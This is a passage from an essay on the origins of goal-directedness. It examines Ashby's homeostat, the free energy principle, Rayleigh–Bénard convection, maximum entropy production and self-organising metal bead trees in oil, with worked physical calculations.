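The homeostat changed the connections that made its magnets return, whereas a marble cannot reshape its bowl. Ashby pointed out that an ordinary autopilot connected to the wing flaps the wrong way round would keep increasing the plane's roll. An ultrastable autopilot, which could change its own connections as the homeostat did, would stop doing so once the roll passed a limit.

But Ashby had still built in the limits. He chose the angles of the magnets as the variables to keep within bounds, set the bounds at about 45 degrees, and made the switches move when those bounds were crossed. He also supplied the 25 settings on each switch. Such a machine finds its own way to reach its goal, but the goal comes from whoever chose the limits and the sensor. Ashby explained how to change the goal by changing the sensor. Suppose a machine changes its settings until its variables stay between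 0 and 10, and a sensor turns some outside quantity *a* into the signal 5*a* − 20. The machine will then hold *a* between 4 and 6. If someone replaces the sensor with one whose signal is 5*a* + 5, the same machine will hold *a* between −1 and 1.

Di Paolo (2006) explains that an organism's *essential variables*, such as body temperature and blood sugar, are the ones closely tied to its survival, so the organism can die if they go outside their limits. Ashby chose the homeostat's limit. A relay closed at 45 degrees, but reaching that point did not endanger the machine, and he could have set the relay to close at 30 degrees without making the machine any more or less likely to last. He thought natural selection could give organisms triggers that act before their essential variables reach a dangerous value.

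He also thought some organisms behaved like his machine. His first example was *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal that the zoologist Herbert Jennings had studied. When Jennings released red particles over it, the animal bent aside, then briefly reversed the beating of its cilia, then contracted into its tube, and finally broke loose and swam away. As in the homeostat, one response replaced another until the irritation stopped. But *Stentor* usually went through its responses in the same order, starting with the ones that interrupted its feeding least. The homeostat's settings had no such order, which suggests that much of *Stentor*'s search had already taken place during its evolution.

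Stefano Franchi has argued that Ashby's work leads to a view of living systems as passive, "sleeping" machines. *For Biological Systems, Maintaining Essential Variables Within Viability Limits Is Not Passive* (2013) replies that Ashby built the homeostat to study adaptation, which is distinct from autonomy, and that organisms actively keep their essential variables within limits. That seems right, because once the homeostat was stable, its magnets could rest at the centre until someone disturbed them. An organism has to keep working to stay alive even when undisturbed.

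### Grading goals by how far ahead a system looks

The homeostat changed its settings only after a magnet had gone too far. A cat chasing a mouse does better, because it runs toward where the mouse is going to be. Rosenblueth and his colleagues had already ranked behaviour by how much prediction it involves. An amoeba following a moving source predicts nothing, the cat predicts the mouse's path, and a person throwing a stone at a moving target has to predict the paths of both the target and the stone.

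Beni and Friston (2024), in *Carving teleology at its joints*, propose a related ranking of goal-directedness by *temporal depth*, which is how far into the future a system's internal model extends. The most advanced kind requires a model that covers the consequences of actions the system has not taken and may never take.

Their proposal relies on the *free energy principle*, which Karl Friston, a neuroscientist, developed. According to this principle, we can describe a system that maintains itself as reducing the surprise of what it senses. The surprise of an observation *o*, under a model *m*, is −ln P(o | m). If an animal's model gives a comfortable body temperature a probability of 0.9 and an overheated one a probability of 0.1, their surprises are about 0.1 and 2.3. Surprise is often hard to calculate, so the theory uses a quantity that can never be smaller than it:

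F = −ln P(o | m) + D.

Here D measures how far the system's beliefs about the causes of the observation are from the best beliefs the model allows, and it is never negative. F is the *variational free energy*, a statistical quantity different from the thermodynamic free energy U − TS. An overheated animal can reduce F by coming to believe that it is hot, which lowers D, or by moving into the shade, which changes what it senses.

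Some systems can also compare actions by the free energy they expect to follow from each. Beni and Friston describe this *expected free energy* as the expected cost of an action minus the information it should yield. Someone with a cup of very hot tea might add cold milk because she expects to burn her tongue, or take a tiny sip to find out how hot the tea is. The tea cools at a rate that depends only on the present difference between its temperature and the room's. Beni and Friston group evolution with the cooling tea, because natural selection acts on existing variants and does not compare the results of possible ones. The thermostat set to 20 °C also belongs in this group, since its heater responds only to the present error.

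The free energy principle does not easily distinguish between some very different systems. A pendulum that keeps returning to its usual position reduces surprise in much the same way a person does. The principle also does not by itself distinguish a system that regulates something from one that produces its own parts. Beni and Friston attribute a basic form of goal-directedness even to the cooling tea, because they model its cooling as negative feedback.

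Beni and Friston rely on temporal depth to make distinctions that the free energy principle does not. But temporal depth is an objective measure only if there is a fact about which model a system contains, as opposed to which model describes it well. They warn that such models are idealised and that we cannot read conclusions about agency directly off them. They also do not calculate the temporal depth of any actual organism.

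Temporal depth would answer only part of the question, even if someone could measure it. Suppose the thermostat has a weather forecast and a program that compares heating plans. If the forecast is −5 °C tonight, the program can raise the setting to about 21.1 °C as the cold arrives, which keeps the room at 18.5 °C. The device now plans hours ahead and compares actions it has not taken, so by that measure it should rank well above an amoeba. But it still cannot replace its own sensor, and a cold night does it no more harm than a warm one.

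## Convection cells, candle flames and hurricanes

Whirlpools, flames and storms, unlike thermostats, form without a designer when energy flows through a material, and they disappear when the flow stops. They are examples of *self-organisation*, in which a driven system develops regular structure that nothing outside imposes. Self-organised structures stay far from equilibrium, as organisms do, so they seem a natural place to look for the first goals. Deacon and García-Valdecasas think life depends on self-organised processes but that these processes are only terminal, like sugar spreading through tea.

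### How a heated layer starts to turn over

The most thoroughly studied example is *Rayleigh–Bénard convection*. Suppose a layer of oil 5 millimetres deep fills the gap between two flat metal plates, and the lower plate is warmer. The oil near the bottom expands and becomes less dense than the oil above it, but if the temperature difference is small, the oil stays still and heat passes up through it by conduction.

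To see why, imagine that a small blob of oil happens to drift upward. It is now warmer than its surroundings, so it tends to float higher. But viscosity slows it down, and meanwhile it loses heat to the cooler oil around it. If it loses heat quickly enough, it stops being buoyant before it gets anywhere. By a rough estimate, a blob as large as the layer is deep takes a time of ν/(gαΔTd) to rise and d²/κ to lose its heat. The second time divided by the first is the *Rayleigh number*:

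Ra = gαΔTd³/(νκ).

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, α is the fraction by which the oil expands per degree, and ΔT is the temperature difference between the plates. The oil's depth is d, its viscosity is ν, and κ measures how quickly heat spreads through it. The oil starts to turn over between rigid plates when Ra reaches about 1,708. This threshold is far above 1 mainly because the rough estimate leaves out most of the drag.

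For a light silicone oil, α is about 0.001 per degree, ν is about 5 × 10⁻⁵ square metres per second (50 times the value for water) and κ is about 10⁻⁷ square metres per second. The flow therefore starts at

ΔT = 1,708νκ/(gαd³) ≈ 7 °C.

Depth has a large effect because it is cubed in the formula. A layer 1 centimetre deep needs a temperature difference of less than 1 °C, while one 2.5 millimetres deep needs about 56 °C.

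The warm oil cannot rise everywhere at once, because cool oil has to come down to replace it. The layer divides into long parallel rolls, each about as wide as the layer is deep, with neighbouring rolls turning in opposite directions. As the flow speeds up, it evens out the temperature inside the layer, which weakens the buoyancy until it only just balances drag. The rolls then turn at a steady rate for as long as heat keeps flowing.

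Deacon and García-Valdecasas mention the hexagonal cells that form in heated oil. In an open pan, much of this flow is driven by surface tension, which is weaker where the surface is warmer. The cooler surface around a warm spot pulls oil away from it, and warm oil rises from below to replace it. This effect grows in proportion to depth, while buoyancy grows in proportion to depth cubed, so surface tension matters most in thin layers. In an open pan with 5 millimetres of the same silicone oil, surface tension could start the flow at a temperature difference of only one or two degrees.

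### Three reasons for calling the cells terminal

Deacon and García-Valdecasas give three reasons for classing such structures as terminal even though they are far from equilibrium. One is that they undermine themselves. Convection carries heat from the hot plate to the cold one faster than conduction would, so it helps use up the temperature difference that drives it. The 2021 article *On the naturalisation of teleology* makes the stronger claim that self-organising systems are specifically organised to undermine the boundary conditions they depend on.

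Convection in a pan of oil cooling on a switched-off stove uses up the temperature difference that drives it, but in a laboratory a heater can keep the lower plate warm for years. Deacon and García-Valdecasas accept that this self-undermining is not a problem while the gradient lasts. Organisms also use up what they live on. Yeast in a sealed flask of grape juice consumes the sugar faster as it multiplies. The useful difference is that a starving yeast cell can go dormant, whereas nothing in the oil slows the flow to make the heat last.

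They also argue that the form of the cells comes entirely from the gradient and the material. The "self" in "self-organisation" means only that nothing outside imposes the pattern. No individual self inside the oil produces it either.

The evidence partly contradicts this, because the form also depends on the layer's history. The physicists Friedrich Busse and John Whitehead used a bright light and a mask to start rolls of a chosen width, and then removed the light. Some of these patterns gave way to new rolls of a different width, at right angles to the old ones. Attard (2012), in *Optimising Principle for Non-Equilibrium Phase Transitions and Pattern Formation*, simulated the same change and got widths that agreed with the measurements. At a Rayleigh number of 10,000, rolls that started within a certain range of widths did not change. Narrower rolls did, but not always to the same width.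 In a layer 5 millimetres deep, nine trials that all started with rolls about 2.9 millimetres wide would have ended with widths of about 4.6 millimetres four times, 5.2 millimetres three times, and 4.1 and 6 millimetres once each.

The same oil between the same plates can settle into several different patterns, depending on how it started. This is a very limited kind of memory, and it isn't evidence of a self, since a marble in a bowl with several dents also ends up in a place that depends on where it started.

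Their remaining reason is that convection cells cannot reproduce. A cell can set the oil next to it moving, but it contains nothing to carry its form elsewhere. If someone pours the oil into a deeper pan and heats it, the new cells will be wider, whatever size the old ones were. A candle flame comes a little closer to reproducing, since it can light another candle, but the size of the new flame depends on the new wick.

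This is a real difference from bacteria, but it doesn't determine whether an individual system has a goal. Mules, for example, look for food even though they are usually sterile.

### Do driven systems maximise entropy production?

The argument about self-undermining also relies on the *maximum entropy production* hypothesis, which holds that a driven system with many possible behaviors settles into the one that produces entropy fastest, within the limits set by its materials and surroundings. Deacon and García-Valdecasas think regular flows displace less regular ones because regular flows dissipate energy more efficiently, and they conclude that the stable pattern results from reaching the highest possible rate of entropy production. If they are right, convection fits their definition of a terminal process, because it moves toward a maximum fixed by outside conditions.

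This goes further than the second law, which doesn't require entropy to rise as fast as possible.

When heat flows through a layer at a rate F from a plate at temperature T₁ to a cooler plate at T₂, it produces entropy at the rate

F(1/T₂ − 1/T₁),

with temperatures in kelvins. At a Rayleigh number of 5,000, the difference across the silicone oil is about 20 °C. With the upper plate at 20 °C, conduction alone would carry about 610 watts per square metre. Attard calculates that rolls carry 2.1 times as much heat as conduction, or about 1,290 watts. Convection therefore raises entropy production from about 0.14 to 0.29 watts per kelvin per square metre, as the hypothesis predicts.

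If the experimenter instead fixes the heat flow at 1,290 watts and lets the lower plate's temperature vary, the oil still convects, even though convection now produces less entropy than conduction would. Conduction alone would need a temperature difference of about 43 °C to carry that much heat, and would produce entropy at about 0.56 watts per kelvin per square metre. The rolls need a difference of only 20 °C and produce about half as much entropy. They therefore reduce the temperature difference that drives them, without eliminating it. If the flow stopped, the lower plate would warm up until convection started again.

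Bartlett and Virgo (2016), in *Maximum Entropy Production Is Not a Steady State Attractor*, point out that most earlier studies of convection used fixed temperatures. Maximising entropy production is then the same as maximising heat flow, so those studies could not show which was being maximised.

A fairer test fixes neither the plates' temperatures nor the heat flow between them. Bartlett and Bullock (2014), in *Natural Convection of a 2D Boussinesq Fluid does NOT Maximise Entropy Production*, simulated a fluid layer between two plates that each received heat at a fixed rate, ten times higher for the lower plate, and lost it in proportion to their own temperature. The fluid produces no entropy when no heat crosses it, or when the heat flow reaches its maximum and the plates are at the same temperature. Entropy production is highest in between, at about 37% of the maximum heat flow.

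Bartlett and Bullock tried fluids with Rayleigh numbers from about 540 to 100 million, and every one settled at a heat flow well above that maximum. Their choice of plates could have kept the fluids from reaching it, so Bartlett and Virgo changed how readily the plates lost heat to make the fluid settle near the maximum. They ran 48 combinations of viscosity and heat diffusion. The heat flow changed smoothly from one fluid to the next and passed straight through the maximum, whereas the results should have bunched around it if it attracted the system.

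In Attard's simulations, neither maximum nor minimum entropy production predicted the final width of the convection rolls. Total entropy rose throughout each change of pattern, as the second law requires, but the rate of entropy production went down as well as up.

Some calculations support a principle based on the amount of entropy rather than how fast it grows. Kita (2007), in *Entropy Change through Rayleigh-Bénard Convective Transition with Rigid Boundaries*, found that rolls in a thin gas have the highest entropy of the regular patterns that could form. But Attard found that the fluid's entropy doesn't predict the width of the rolls either.

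Bartlett and Virgo suggest that convection maximises heat flow divided by temperature difference. This works for the case they studied, whether the fluid stays still or moves, but it doesn't work for the width of the convection rolls. That is because maximising this ratio at a fixed temperature difference means maximising heat flow, which Attard's results rule out.

These tests cover simple fluids, and the two simulations by Bartlett and his colleagues were in two dimensions. Models that assume maximum entropy production have predicted how much heat the Earth's atmosphere carries, but Bartlett and Virgo do not know why those predictions work. They think the hypothesis might hold only in systems with more freedom than a single fluid has. Still, convection was supposed to be one of the best examples of the hypothesis, and Deacon and García-Valdecasas use it as one.

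I think they can keep their classification, but they need to change the definition. The oil settles where the heat it can carry matches the heat the plates supply, and this balance need not maximize or minimize anything. Convection is like the spreading of sugar because neither the oil nor the sugar produces the boundary conditions that determine where it settles.

### The hurricane objection

A hurricane is a harder case because it helps gather its own energy. Water evaporates from a warm sea, rises and condenses, which releases heat. The warmed air rises further, the pressure at the surface falls, and more air rushes in across the sea. The Earth's rotation makes this air spiral, and the stronger winds evaporate more water. The storm can keep its shape for days while the air and water in it are constantly replaced.

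A reviewer asked García-Valdecasas and Deacon whether hurricanes might be targeted in the way living things are. They answered no, because a hurricane spontaneously dissipates the energy gradients that started it. It therefore does no work that opposes the increase of entropy, and it causes its own end by using up all the available gradients.

This answer has two problems. They count stirring sugar into tea as target-directed even though it speeds up the increase of entropy, so doing the same can't disqualify the hurricane. Hurricanes also don't always use up their energy supply. They stir up cold water from below, which can weaken them, but many dissipate because they reach land or a colder sea.

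Nothing in a hurricane responds to the danger of dissipating. Large-scale winds carry it toward land as readily as toward warm water. Its own winds evaporate water wherever they blow, and when there is less warm water, the storm weakens.

### Goals as attractors

Heylighen's *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness* defines a goal as a far-from-equilibrium attractor. This definition explains plasticity and persistence without appealing to a future cause, and it excludes the marble, which comes to rest at equilibrium.

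But this account seems to include convection. If someone stirs the oil and then leaves it alone, the rolls form again, and they are far from equilibrium. Since rolls of several widths are stable, the account would also imply that the oil has several possible goals and that its starting state decides which one it pursues, which is hard to believe. Heylighen adds that sufficiently resilient attractors tend to arise in complex networks of chemical reactions, which then maintain themselves. Requiring such a network would exclude the oil, but then a system would count as goal-directed because it maintains itself rather than because it has an attractor.

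García-Valdecasas and Deacon accept that self-organising processes can return to an earlier attractor after a disturbance, but deny that these processes *initiate* work to counter the disturbance. Buoyancy does do work as convection rolls form again, and a distinction from the philosopher Mark Bickhard helps explain what "initiate" means here.

### Two grades of self-maintenance

A candle flame melts wax, which climbs the wick and turns to vapour in the heat. The vapour burns, and the hot gas rises and draws in fresh air from below. The flame therefore produces several of the conditions it needs to continue. Bickhard calls this *simple* self-maintenance, because the flame can't change what it does in order to find better conditions (discussed in Hinrichs, Albarracin and colleagues, 2026, *Life as Plasmas*). When the wax runs low, the flame keeps burning in the same way until it goes out.

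In *recursive* self-maintenance, a system switches between processes to survive when conditions change. Bickhard's example is a bacterium that changes direction when its surroundings get worse.

The candle flame is a difficult case for Deacon and García-Valdecasas because it seems to have internalised some of its boundary conditions. They can reply that it makes neither the wick nor the wax. They also require linked processes to limit as well as support each other, whereas the processes that sustain the flame make the wax run out sooner. The autogen, discussed below, is their attempt to describe chemical processes that both support and limit each other.

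It is less clear whether a flame can benefit from anything. Christensen and Bickhard, in *The Process Dynamics of Normative Function*, hold that a process is useful to a self-generating system if it helps that system to continue. They argue that this is objective, because a system that continues differs physically from one that falls into equilibrium. A cell is a self-generating system, but a rock isn't, because it holds together without doing any work and doesn't repair itself when it breaks. They also discuss the howl of a loudspeaker whose sound feeds back into its microphone. The howl contributes to its own existence, but the amplifier does almost all the work of producing it, whereas a cell contains the machinery that turns energy into useful forms.

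If whatever helps something continue were good for it, melted wax would be good for a flame. Bedau would presumably object to this, as he did to the idea that water is good for a vortex. *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* (Mossio, Saborido and Moreno, 2009) adds that the system must be differentiated into parts that depend on one another in a closed loop. This fits an animal's heart and lungs much better than a flame, which has hardly any distinct parts. But someone who doubts that flames have interests could still ask why this kind of organisation should create interests.

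Bickhard's distinction shows what the flame and the homeostat each lack. Ashby's homeostat could change its behaviour, but its existence didn't depend on the result. The flame keeps itself going by what it does, but it has no other behaviour to switch to. A non-living structure that kept itself going and also moved toward a better supply of energy would be closer to the bacterium. Experimenters have looked for something like this in metal beads that move through oil toward higher electric current.

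## Metal beads in oil that move toward higher current

*End-directed evolution and the emergence of energy-seeking behavior in a complex system* (Kondepudi, Kay and Dixon, 2015) describes a chain of metal beads that forms in a dish of oil, holds together only while current flows, and moves to places where it draws more current. A candle flame also keeps itself going, but it can't move to a candle with more wax. The researchers think the beads show a simple version of the end-directedness of organisms.

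### How the beads form a tree

The experimenters put 10 to 60 chromium beads, each 4 millimetres across, in a 15-centimetre dish with 60 millilitres of thick oil. A grounded metal ring sat in the oil, and a second electrode hung about 4 centimetres above the surface. They applied 15,000 to 30,000 volts between the ring and the upper electrode, which drove a current of 25 to 100 microamperes (millionths of an ampere) through the air and the oil.

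The electric field pulls positive and negative charge toward opposite sides of each bead, so neighbouring beads attract each other end to end, like bar magnets. Above a threshold voltage, the electrical forces overcome friction and the beads start to leave the middle of the dish. The voltage also stirs the oil, and the moving oil pushes the beads around. The beads link into strings that grow toward the ring, and when one string touches it, the current rises sharply. Most of the beads end up in a single tree, with its trunk at the ring and its branches swaying in the oil. If someone turns off the voltage, the tree falls apart.

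The power supply delivers energy at a rate equal to the voltage V times the current I. When this energy becomes heat at temperature T, it creates entropy at the rate

Σ = VI/T.

At 26,000 volts, 50 microamperes and 300 kelvins, the power is 1.3 watts and Σ is about 4.3 millijoules per kelvin per second. The voltage and temperature hardly change during a run, so Σ rises and falls with the current.

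Repeated runs at the same voltage produce trees that differ greatly in shape but draw nearly the same current. Kondepudi and his co-authors therefore identify the end toward which a tree develops as a rate of entropy production, not a particular shape.

### Gates, tilts and broken branches

In one test of this idea, they moved the upper electrode off centre so that a tree would draw more current at some parts of the ring than at others. Two plastic gates kept the foot of a tree where the current was low, and the tree moved back and forth between them. When the experimenters opened a gate, the tree travelled along the ring to a place where it drew more current.

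They also let a tree settle and then tilted the dish by 5 degrees for 5 seconds, which shifted the tree to a place with less current. Once the dish was level again, the tree moved back. When they coated part of the ring with a material of high electrical resistance, a tree that started on bare metal moved to the edge of the coating and then backed away.

Trees also recovered from damage. When the experimenters cut off a piece with several branches, its beads reattached, sometimes in a new arrangement, and the current returned to its earlier value.

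To find out why the beads form one big tree, Kondepudi and colleagues arranged 20 beads by hand into several small ones, such as ten trees of two beads or four trees of five. Longer trees drew more total current, and a single tree of 20 beads drew the most. They then tilted the dish repeatedly, for 10 seconds at a time. Short trees tended to regroup into longer ones, while long trees were more likely to return to their original length. Small trees can therefore stay as they are until something shakes them.

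The tree has both of Nagel's marks of goal-directedness, persistence and plasticity, but so does the marble. Unlike the marble, the tree is far from equilibrium, and the current it moves toward helps hold it together. Whether this amounts to having a goal depends partly on what makes the tree move.

### What pulls the tree

In 2015 nobody had a theory that explained why the current rises. In *Oscillatory dynamics of an electrically driven dissipative structure*, De Bari, Dixon and colleagues (2019) proposed a mechanism for one part of the behaviour, the side-to-side swinging of a tree whose foot cannot move. In their trials the swinging lasted as long as eight hours. They suggest that the tree drains charge from the oil around its tip faster than the electrode replaces it. Oil further away then holds more charge and attracts the tip. By the time the tip has drained that oil too, charge has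 built up again in the first spot, and the tip swings back.

Their model puts the tip of the tree on a line. The charge *y* at each point on the line changes at the rate

dy/dt = σ(C − y) − c₁y/(d² + c₂),

where C is the most charge that point can hold and d is its distance from the tip. The constant σ sets how fast the electrode supplies charge, and c₁ and c₂ set how strongly the tip drains it. In one of their runs all three constants equal 1. If the tip stayed still, the charge at its own position would then settle at half the maximum, while the charge three units away would settle at 91%. A second equation moves the tip according to the electrical forces from all these charges, minus the drag of the oil.

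The real trees behaved much as the model predicted. In one test, a magnet held a tree at one end of its swing for about 100 seconds, which should have let charge build up elsewhere. In six of seven trials, the tree moved faster after its release than in its ordinary swings. The experimenters also compared a swinging tree with one that a magnet held near the electrode, where the current is usually highest. They subtracted an estimate of the current that would flow without a tree and found that the swinging tree drew an average of 51% of the peak current, while the stationary one drew 35%.

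Swinging increases the current because the charge pulls the tip to where there is more charge to carry away. The equations have no term that compares currents or favours a higher one.

The model has only one dimension, so it cannot show a tree travelling round the ring. De Bari and colleagues acknowledge that it also does not yet reproduce cases in which a tree crossed a region with little charge to reach a richer one. Electrical forces act at a distance, so a large amount of charge on the far side could pull a tree across a poor region even if the tree cannot anticipate what is there, although such a detour looks more purposeful than rolling downhill.

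### Two trees that share their charge

If something tugs a speaker's jaw down mid-word, the upper lip moves further than usual to complete the sound. In *Functional Interdependence in Coupled Dissipative Structures*, De Bari, Paxton and colleagues (2021) looked for similar compensation between two bead trees. Each tree had five beads and its own connection to ground, so the researchers could measure the two currents separately. After the trees had swung freely for a while, a magnet under the dish pulled one of them away from the electrode and held it there for ten minutes.

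The current through the captive tree fell. When the feet of the trees were 2 centimetres apart, the current through the free tree rose, and it swung about half a millimetre wider. At about 6 centimetres it also swung wider, but the rise in current was smaller and not statistically significant. At 10 centimetres the free tree showed no significant change. There were only four trials at each distance. The paper gives each current relative to its own average, so it is unclear how much of the lost current the free tree made up.

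De Bari and colleagues attribute the compensation to a "goal" that the trees share, to maximise entropy production. Their own simulation suggests a simpler explanation. It includes only charges and forces but produces much the same pattern, because the captive tree leaves behind charge that the free one can collect.

They also mention another group's model of error correction in the nervous system, based on a rusty bucket. Suppose water runs steadily into a bucket with two equal holes at the bottom. If someone plugs one hole, the water rises until it is four times as deep, and the other hole then leaks twice as fast. The total outflow returns to its original rate, even though the bucket has no goal.

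### Does the tree forage?

Kondepudi, De Bari and Dixon (2020), in *Dissipative Structures, Organisms and Evolution*, argue that a tree of beads collects what it needs to continue when it moves toward charge-rich oil, because current through the beads creates the forces that keep them together. They argue that the tree's function comes from its own activity, whereas a machine gets its function from whoever designs or uses it. They conclude that organisms are complicated relatives of the bead tree, not complicated machines. De Bari, Kondepudi and colleagues (2024), in *Bio-analog dissipative structures and principles of biological behavior*, connect this view with Erwin Bauer, who in the early twentieth century looked for general laws of the movement of living matter. They attribute end-directedness, self-maintenance and adaptability to non-living structures as well as to organisms.

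The bead experiment supports part of the idea that goal-directedness can arise without a designer. The experimenters built the dish, but they did not choose the shape of the tree that the beads formed or program its route. The tree still moved to places that helped sustain it.

The tree of beads produces few of the conditions it depends on. It helps maintain the forces between its beads, but it doesn't make the beads, oil or voltage, and it uses up the charge around it. In Deacon and García-Valdecasas's terms, nearly all its boundary conditions remain external. This is a more serious objection than the fact that the experimenters impose the voltage, which can't be decisive because plants don't make sunlight either.

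The tree also has no target value of its own. After damage, its current returns to the old level, though its shape may change. Kondepudi and his co-authors compare this to a wound that heals with a scar but without loss of function. But the tree stores no record of its earlier shape or current. The voltage, the number of beads and the layout of the dish determine the current, and if someone raises the voltage, the tree settles at a higher current. A thermostat resists that kind of change because its setting stays the same.

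Electrical forces push the tree toward higher current, but that alone does little to rule out goal-directedness, since forces move every molecule in a bacterium too. A better question is whether the tree would still move toward higher current if doing so harmed it. This is hard to answer with the beads because more current generally goes with a more stable tree.

The 2020 review also describes pellets of benzoquinone, a water-soluble solid, floating on water in a dish. As they dissolve, they change the surface tension around them, which pushes them along. They gather into a flock that tends to move toward water containing less benzoquinone, where they dissolve faster and so produce entropy faster. Kondepudi and colleagues call this foraging as well. But moving there makes the pellets disappear sooner, so it is hard to see how this could be good for them. If both the beads and the pellets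 count as foragers by the same reasoning, that reasoning does not depend on whether anything benefits.

### Is there a maximum?

An anonymous referee of the 2020 review objected that its authors kept writing that their systems maximise entropy production, although their earlier experiments showed only that it rises. In the journal's *Review Reports*, the referee suggested testing the claim by building trees by hand that ought to conduct better than the ones that form naturally, perhaps with trunks two beads wide or with branches that join up. If these trees drew more current but did not last once the voltage was on, that would count against the idea that the beads maximise entropy production.

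The published article does not report such a test. Its authors write only that a tree built with the voltage off may or may not keep its shape when the voltage is turned on, because the moving oil can rearrange it. Another referee accepted the experimental results but rejected the contrast between organisms and machines, because the same physical equations apply to living things and industrial equipment such as chemical reactors.

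In 2015, Kondepudi and his co-authors had made the weaker claim that entropy production rises, and said that no experiment could establish whether it reached the maximum. Whether it rises depends on the power supply. At 26,000 volts and 50 microamperes, the resistance between the electrodes is 520 million ohms. If the beads rearrange themselves and lower it by a tenth, the power rises from 1.3 to about 1.44 watts when the supply holds the voltage constant, but falls to 1.17 watts when it holds the current constant. In the second case the rearrangement reduces entropy production, just as convection does when the experimenter fixes the heat flow. Some earlier researchers who worked with similar beads described them as moving toward minimum dissipation.

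A constant voltage doesn't guarantee that the current will rise. An incandescent bulb draws roughly ten times as much current when first switched on as it does once the filament is hot, because heat raises the filament's resistance. Kondepudi and his co-authors use a simple resistor to make the same point, and they accept that no general theory predicts which systems will behave like the beads.

It also matters which part of the system produces the entropy that Σ measures. In the later bead experiments, a tree typically added about 0.2 microamperes to the 10.5 that flowed without it, or about 2%, which suggests that most of the dissipation happens outside the tree. The oil's temperature supports this. If all 1.3 watts went into the 60 millilitres of oil, the oil would warm by a degree in about a minute and a half, but its temperature varied by less than a tenth of a degree. Most of the heat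 must therefore appear in the air above the oil.

### Swenson's law

The idea that the beads maximise entropy production comes partly from Rod Swenson, who proposed a *law of maximum entropy production* in the late 1980s. Under this law, a system takes whichever available path, or combination of paths, increases entropy fastest, given the constraints. The law goes further than the convection hypothesis above because it covers the path a system takes as well as the state it reaches. Swenson also applies it to behaviour, including that of animals.

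Han, Kataman-Kustwan and Bezryadin (2026), in *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production*, tested the law on a system for which they could calculate the maximum. They suspended tiny silver flakes in alcohol between two electrodes, where the flakes linked into conducting chains. A resistor in series with the sample limited the current. If a chain had no resistance, the whole circuit would dissipate V²/R, where V is the applied voltage and R is the resistance of the resistor. With 80 volts and 500,000 ohms, that is 12.8 milliwatts. The chain alone can dissipate at most a quarter of this, which happens when its resistance equals R.

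In 21 runs, the current ended at an average of 97% of its maximum, so the circuit as a whole came close to the highest possible entropy production, but the chains did not come close to theirs. At that current, a chain has only about 3.5% of the resistor's resistance, so nearly all the heat appears in the resistor and the chain dissipates about 13% of the most it could. Han and colleagues conclude that any version of the principle must specify whether it concerns the structure, the energy supply or both.

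They then connected two samples side by side, and usually only one of them formed a good chain. They interpret this as natural selection among non-living structures, in which the most efficient path survives. Once one chain forms, it can cut the voltage across both samples from nearly 80 volts to about 3, which is too low for a second chain to form because the flakes need about 40 volts to start linking up.

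But two good chains would conduct better than one, bringing the circuit to about 98% of the maximum instead of 97%, by the same arithmetic. The difference is small, but it counts against the law because the first chain to form prevents a combination of paths that would produce entropy slightly faster. A defender could reply that, given the constraints, the second path was no longer available. But if the constraints include changes the system has already made to itself, the law becomes much harder to test.

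Han and his co-authors describe earlier experiments in which chains of carbon nanotubes overheated and broke when they carried too much current. Like the benzoquinone pellets, these chains could destroy themselves by producing entropy faster.

This is also the main difficulty in applying the law to organisms. Following Deacon and García-Valdecasas, Froese, Karelin and Ikegami point out in *Making meaning matter with irruption theory* that an organism that used up its free energy as fast as possible would soon die. They add that the law does not distinguish the behaviour of a living thing from the turning of a convection cell. Swenson answers that living things use stored energy and information to reach energy sources they otherwise couldn't, and so open up new ways to dissipate energy.

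A squirrel that buries an acorn in autumn delays the use of the acorn's energy by months, but it may survive the winter as a result and go on to use far more energy than the acorn contained. This fits Swenson's answer, but Froese and colleagues object that physical laws have no foresight. A system can only take a path that is open to it now, so explaining the autumn digging by the energy the squirrel will use in spring would be backward causation. Natural selection could explain the digging if ancestors that buried food left more offspring, but the law would add little to that explanation.

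Kondepudi and his co-authors also saw a connection between their beads and physicist Jeremy England's work on how driven matter comes to absorb more energy. England's approach doesn't require a new law, because it starts from the known statistics of molecules.

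## Driven molecules and the energy cost of a non-equilibrium state

A molecule in a warm liquid keeps changing shape because its neighbours keep colliding with it. Physicists therefore describe it with a probability distribution, which gives the chance of finding it in each possible state. An undriven molecule approaches its equilibrium distribution, which depends only on the temperature and the energies of those states. If the energies stay fixed, maintaining any other distribution requires continuing work.

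Horowitz, Zhou and England (2017), in *Minimum energetic cost to maintain a target nonequilibrium state*, calculated the least work needed to keep a system in a given nonequilibrium state. The "target" is whatever distribution the person doing the calculation chooses.

### A molecule at 90%

Suppose a protein has a working shape and a misfolded shape of equal energy, and thermal motion switches it between them at a rate *r* in each direction. At equilibrium, it spends half its time in each shape. To keep it in the working shape 90% of the time, a cell needs an extra route back from the misfolded shape. Many cells have *chaperones*, proteins that use a fuel molecule called ATP to refold other proteins.

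Thermal motion takes proteins out of the working shape at a rate of 0.9*r* per protein and brings them back at 0.1*r*, so the chaperones have to make up a net loss of 0.8*r*. Each return takes at least kT ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2kT, of work, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. It takes work for the same reason that pumping gas from a low-pressure tank into a high-pressure one does. The least possible power is therefore

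0.8*r* × 2.2kT ≈ 1.76*r*kT per protein.

If each protein switches about once a second, a mole of them (6 × 10²³) needs at least 4.4 kilowatts at room temperature, about as much as two electric kettles. If they switch once an hour, the minimum falls to 1.2 watts. Keeping more of the proteins in the working shape takes surprisingly little extra power. The minimum is 4.5*r*kT for 99% and 6.9*r*kT for 99.9%.

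For a system with any number of states, the minimum power P is

P = kT Σ (Rᵢⱼpⱼ − Rⱼᵢpᵢ) ln(Rᵢⱼpⱼ / Rⱼᵢpᵢ).

Here pᵢ is the target probability of state i, and Rᵢⱼ is the rate at which the undriven system jumps from state j to state i. The sum counts each pair of states once. The first bracket is the net flow between the two states, and the logarithm measures how far the pair is from balance. At equilibrium the flows between every pair cancel, so P is zero. With two states of equal energy, the formula gives the 1.76*r*kT above.

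The minimum power P equals the rate at which the system would begin to lose free energy if the driving stopped.

Real mechanisms usually use more power than the minimum. If a chaperone uses one ATP, which supplies roughly 20kT, for each return and almost never runs in reverse, the power is 16*r*kT, about nine times the minimum. To approach the minimum, the extra route has to carry proteins in both directions much faster than thermal motion does, while favoring the working shape only slightly more than a 90% share requires. At a hundred times the thermal rate, the power can come within half a percent of the minimum.

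Horowitz and colleagues also estimated that keeping a single small protein inside one cubic micrometre of a cell, without a membrane or any attraction to hold it there, would take about 100 ATP molecules per second. That is 1 to 100 times the heat that fast-growing microbes release per protein, so a cell benefits from using a membrane instead.

### What the bound leaves out

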